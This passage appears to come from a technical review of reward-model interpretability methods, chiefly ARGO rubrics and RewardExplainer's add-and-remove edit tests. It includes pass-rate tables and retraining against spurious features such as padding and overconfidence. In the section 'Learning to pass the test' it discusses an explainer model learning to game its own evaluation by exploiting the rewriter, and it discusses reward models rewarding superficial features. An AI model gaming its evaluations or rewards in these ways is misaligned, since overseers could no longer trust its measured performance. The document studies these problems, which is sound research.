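
| Response | Reward | Rubric: "Prefer named tents" | Rubric: "Prefer lists" |
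|---|---|---|---|
| Named tents, in a list | 1 | Better | Better |
| General advice, in prose | 0 | Worse | Worse |
| Edited: named tents, in prose | 0 | Better | Worse |
| Edited: general advice, in a list | 1 | Worse | Better |

The data contain only the first two kinds of response, so both rubrics match the reward model's preference on every pair. New pairs from the same source won't distinguish the rubrics, because names and lists still occur together. The edited responses show that the first rubric is wrong. A developer who trusted that rubric might discourage useful product names and leave the preference for lists untouched.

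Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their constitutions, several of which may explain a dataset equally well.

In one of OpenAI's own results, ARGO may have given a large weight to a feature that hardly affected the reward model's choices. Sodhi and colleagues also applied ARGO to a reward model for web pages, using pairs with the same content but different visual presentation. The rubrics gave the most weight to content quality, layout and typography. If the content really was the same, its quality could hardly have determined which page the reward model preferred, so ARGO could have given it almost any weight without affecting agreement. In another example, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout and broken buttons. Repairing the buttons and scoring the page again would show whether the reward model rewards working buttons.

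ARGO also scores each rubric as a whole, so a line that contributes nothing can stay in the rubric. Deleting one line and measuring agreement again would show whether the judge needs it. Testing whether the reward model responds to the attribute in that line would still require editing responses, which Sodhi and colleagues don't report doing.

### Adding a mechanism to one response and removing it from the other

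He and colleagues used such edits as the basis of training. Their explainer is a small language model that is given two responses and told which one the reward model scored higher. It then writes short descriptions, called mechanisms, of attributes that might explain the difference. For a pair of answers about mixing red and blue paint, one mechanism was that the higher-scored answer used concise wording instead of conversational filler.

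They trained the explainer as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer writes four sets of mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs.
3. A language model keeps the mechanisms that are clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or weaker in the other, and marks the phrases that express them.
4. GPT-5.4-mini adds each mechanism to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, and the reward model scores both edits.
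5. Mechanisms that pass both tests become examples to prefer, and an equal number that don't become examples to avoid.

Write $y^L$ and $y^H$ for the lower-scored and higher-scored responses. A mechanism $m$ passes both tests if

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = r(y^L_{+m}) - r(y^L) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = r(y^H_{-m}) - r(y^H) < 0.$$

In the paint example, adding concise wording raised the reward by 0.48 points and removing it lowered the reward by 1.20, so the mechanism passed.

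The explainer learns from these results by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with both responses, $M^+$ and $M^-$ are the preferred and rejected mechanisms, $\pi_\theta$ is the explainer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the explainer from before this stage. The formula has the same form as the loss for reward models but compares changes in log-probability instead of rewards. Training makes the mechanisms that passed more likely relative to those that failed.

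### What the training improved

He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms per pair and GPT-5-mini as the rewriter. The table gives the share of mechanisms that passed both tests.

| Reward model | Contrastive Explanations | GPT-4o | Trained Qwen3-4B explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 21.05% | 35.57% | 48.44% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.22% | 38.11% | 42.86% |
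| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 23.10% | 35.00% | 41.43% |

They also trained explainers with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Pass rates ranged from 38.04% to 48.44% across all sizes and reward models, and the larger explainers were not consistently better. For RM-Mistral, the advantage over GPT-4o averaged about six points over three training runs, so it doesn't depend on one lucky run.

The comparison with Contrastive Explanations, Jiang and colleagues' method of editing responses along preset attributes, is less fair. Those attributes include broad ones such as correctness, but He and colleagues tell the rewriter not to fix mistakes or add facts when it adds a mechanism, so it can't make a wrong answer more correct.

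He et al. also measured how often the mechanisms agreed with the reward model's ranking. An LLM judge saw one mechanism and both responses, without knowing which had the higher reward, and picked the response that fitted the mechanism better. For the FsfairX explainer, the judge picked the higher-scored response 91.56% of the time, but only 48.44% of the mechanisms passed both edit tests. For Contrastive Explanations, the figures were 74.47% and 21.05%. Many mechanisms correctly describe a difference between the responses but don't pass the edit tests of whether that difference affects the reward.

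The two measures also help to show what the explainer learned from the edits. A mechanism that doesn't fit the higher-scored response has little chance of passing, because it isn't there to remove. If none of those mechanisms passed, dividing the second measure by the first gives a rough pass rate for the rest:

| Reward model | Fits the higher-scored response | Passes both tests | Pass rate among those that fit |
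|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 73.6% → 91.6% | 32.3% → 48.4% | 44% → 53% |
| RM-Mistral | 78.5% → 86.8% | 38.0% → 42.9% | 48% → 49% |
| Skywork | 60.8% → 86.2% | 27.1% → 41.4% | 45% → 48% |

The arrows run from the Qwen3-4B explainer trained only to imitate GPT-4o to the one also trained on the edits. For RM-Mistral and Skywork, most of the improvement came from getting the direction of the difference between the responses right, and the explainer got only slightly better at picking out the differences that affect the reward. For FsfairX, the two kinds of improvement contributed about equally.

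### Why more than half the mechanisms fail

A mechanism can fail because it is wrong, as "names specific tents" would be for the invented reward model above, but a correct mechanism can also fail.

Sometimes the problem is in the editing process. The rewriter may fail to make the change, or the check in step 3 may reject the mechanism before any edit. He and colleagues seem to count these cases as failures, since 48.44% is 436 out of 900, and the FsfairX explainer wrote 900 mechanisms in total.

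The rewriter can also change something else. Let $a$ be the true effect of the attribute and $c$ the effect of habits that the rewriter shows in both directions, such as tidying the text. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = a + c, \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = -a + c.$$

The mechanism passes only if $a$ is greater than the size of $c$. Testing both ways therefore ensures that tidying alone can't make a false mechanism pass, but it also fails true mechanisms with small effects. With $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0.5$, the changes are +0.8 and +0.2, so the second test fails although the explanation is right. Half the difference between the two changes is 0.3, the correct effect, and reporting it would have kept information that is lost in a pass or fail mark.

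As with RATE, the average is correct only if the side effects are the same in both directions. If they differ, even a mechanism with no effect can pass.

Third, the effect may depend on the rest of the response. Suppose a reward model adds one point if a response contains an example or a statistic, but nothing extra for having both. If the higher-scored response has both and the lower-scored one has neither, adding an example to the lower-scored response raises its score by a point, but removing the example from the higher-scored one leaves its score unchanged because the statistic remains. The explanation "includes an example" therefore fails, although it is true of many responses.

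He and colleagues' summary of RM-Mistral suggests that such conditions are common. They grouped the mechanisms from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences. One is for plain answers with little commentary, and another is for answers that add background and wider implications. Each can be right for different prompts, but neither description includes the conditions under which it applies.

### Any change in the right direction counts

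The tests set no minimum effect, so a gain of 0.01 points counts as much as a gain of 5. If rewording a response moves its reward up or down at random, an irrelevant mechanism has a 50% chance of passing each test and a 25% chance of passing both. A pass rate of 48% could then arise if 31% of the mechanisms were right and always passed, and 25% of the others passed by chance.

Contrastive Explanations fell below 25%, so this can't be exactly how chance works, perhaps because some mechanisms never led to an edit. One could easily measure the real chance rate by scoring harmless edits of similar size. He and colleagues made random edits, but graded only their quality and didn't report how often the edits passed the two reward tests.

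That grading was their main test of the rewriter. For 50 pairs, two language models rated each edit from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the mechanism and left the rest alone. Average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6, compared with 8.0 to 9.4 when the rewriter worked without the check or the marked phrases from step 3. Removals improved the most. But GPT-5-mini rated its own edits, the other grader was also an OpenAI model, and no person checked the results. Random edits got low ratings, but this was inevitable because they were rated on changing a mechanism that the rewriter hadn't been given.

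Two of the three edited pairs in the paper's appendix show problems that high average marks can hide. In one, the prompt asks why waves are always on land, and the mechanism is an invitation to specify the type of wave. The rewriter added the invitation by replacing an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the reward rose by 2.47 points. When the rewriter removed the invitation from the better response, it deleted only that sentence, and the reward fell by 0.31. Most of the larger change probably came from removing the question about the moon.

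In the other, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the mechanism is answering before giving context. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled response that said they had wings. The reward rose by 2.73 points, but the edit also added a clear, correct answer that the response had lacked. Both mechanisms passed and may well be right, but the sizes of the reward gains aren't good evidence of how much they matter.

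### Learning to pass the test

He and colleagues trained the explainer on results from the same kind of test they later used to evaluate it. The evaluation used new pairs and a different rewriter, which rules out simple memorisation. But both rewriters are small OpenAI models with nearly the same instructions, so they may rewrite text in similar ways that the explainer has learned to use.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated an extreme version of this risk. A common way to score explanations that highlight the words behind a classifier's decision is to delete those words and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Hsia and colleagues added a detector that recognised texts with deleted words and reported almost no confidence in the original answer for them. On film reviews, one method's score rose from 0.18 to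 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words for ordinary reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly highlighted words also rose, from 0.01 to 0.65.

RewardExplainer's explainer can't use that trick because the reward model never changes. It can influence the result only through how it words a mechanism, but some wordings may lead the rewriter to improve the whole response. One published prompt asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs, and the lower-scored response says four. Adding a mechanism about clarifying the context to avoid misunderstanding raised that response's reward by 5.56 points, while removing the mechanism from the higher-scored response lowered its reward by 0.33. It's hard to add such a clarification without correcting the answer, and the correction probably accounts for most of the 5.56 points. DPO would still count the mechanism as a success and train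 the explainer to write more like it.

An LLM judge that saw no edits also rated the explainer's mechanisms higher, so the explainer didn't only learn to exploit the rewriter. But those ratings measure how well a mechanism describes the difference between two responses. Repeating the edit tests with rewriters from other developers, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a better check.

### From mechanisms to new training data

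He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for spurious features. For each reward model, they took 50 pairs and, where the reward model disagreed with the human choice, kept the mechanisms that passed both tests. Requiring disagreement is a sensible way to find undeserved rewards, although a single human choice can be wrong. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results.

For RM-Mistral, this left six candidates, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back to them, and using more decisive language than the content justified. Another was adding precise ranges of uncertainty, which seems to conflict with a preference for decisive language unless the two apply to different responses.

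To correct these preferences, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add the suspected features to rejected responses, which kept their rejected label. After a second GPT-4o check, 528 to 811 pairs remained for each reward model. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary preference pairs and trained each reward model further on the mixture. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same total amount of ordinary data. The table gives average scores on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

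| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |

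Ordinary data accounted for 60% to 71% of the gain on RewardHackBench, and without the control this share would have seemed to come from the targeted pairs. The targeted pairs still added a worthwhile 2.5 to 5.3 points for the two older reward models. For Skywork they added less than half a point, which could easily be noise. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, training with targeted pairs raised FsfairX's score by 1.7 points and lowered RM-Mistral's by 1.3 and Skywork's by 0.4.

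The control shows that the targeted pairs were useful, but it doesn't test whether the explainer was needed to choose the features. Padding and overconfidence were already on researchers' lists of spurious features. A second control could have used the same rewriting process with features from such a list, or with features guessed by someone who had read the same 50 pairs and their scores.
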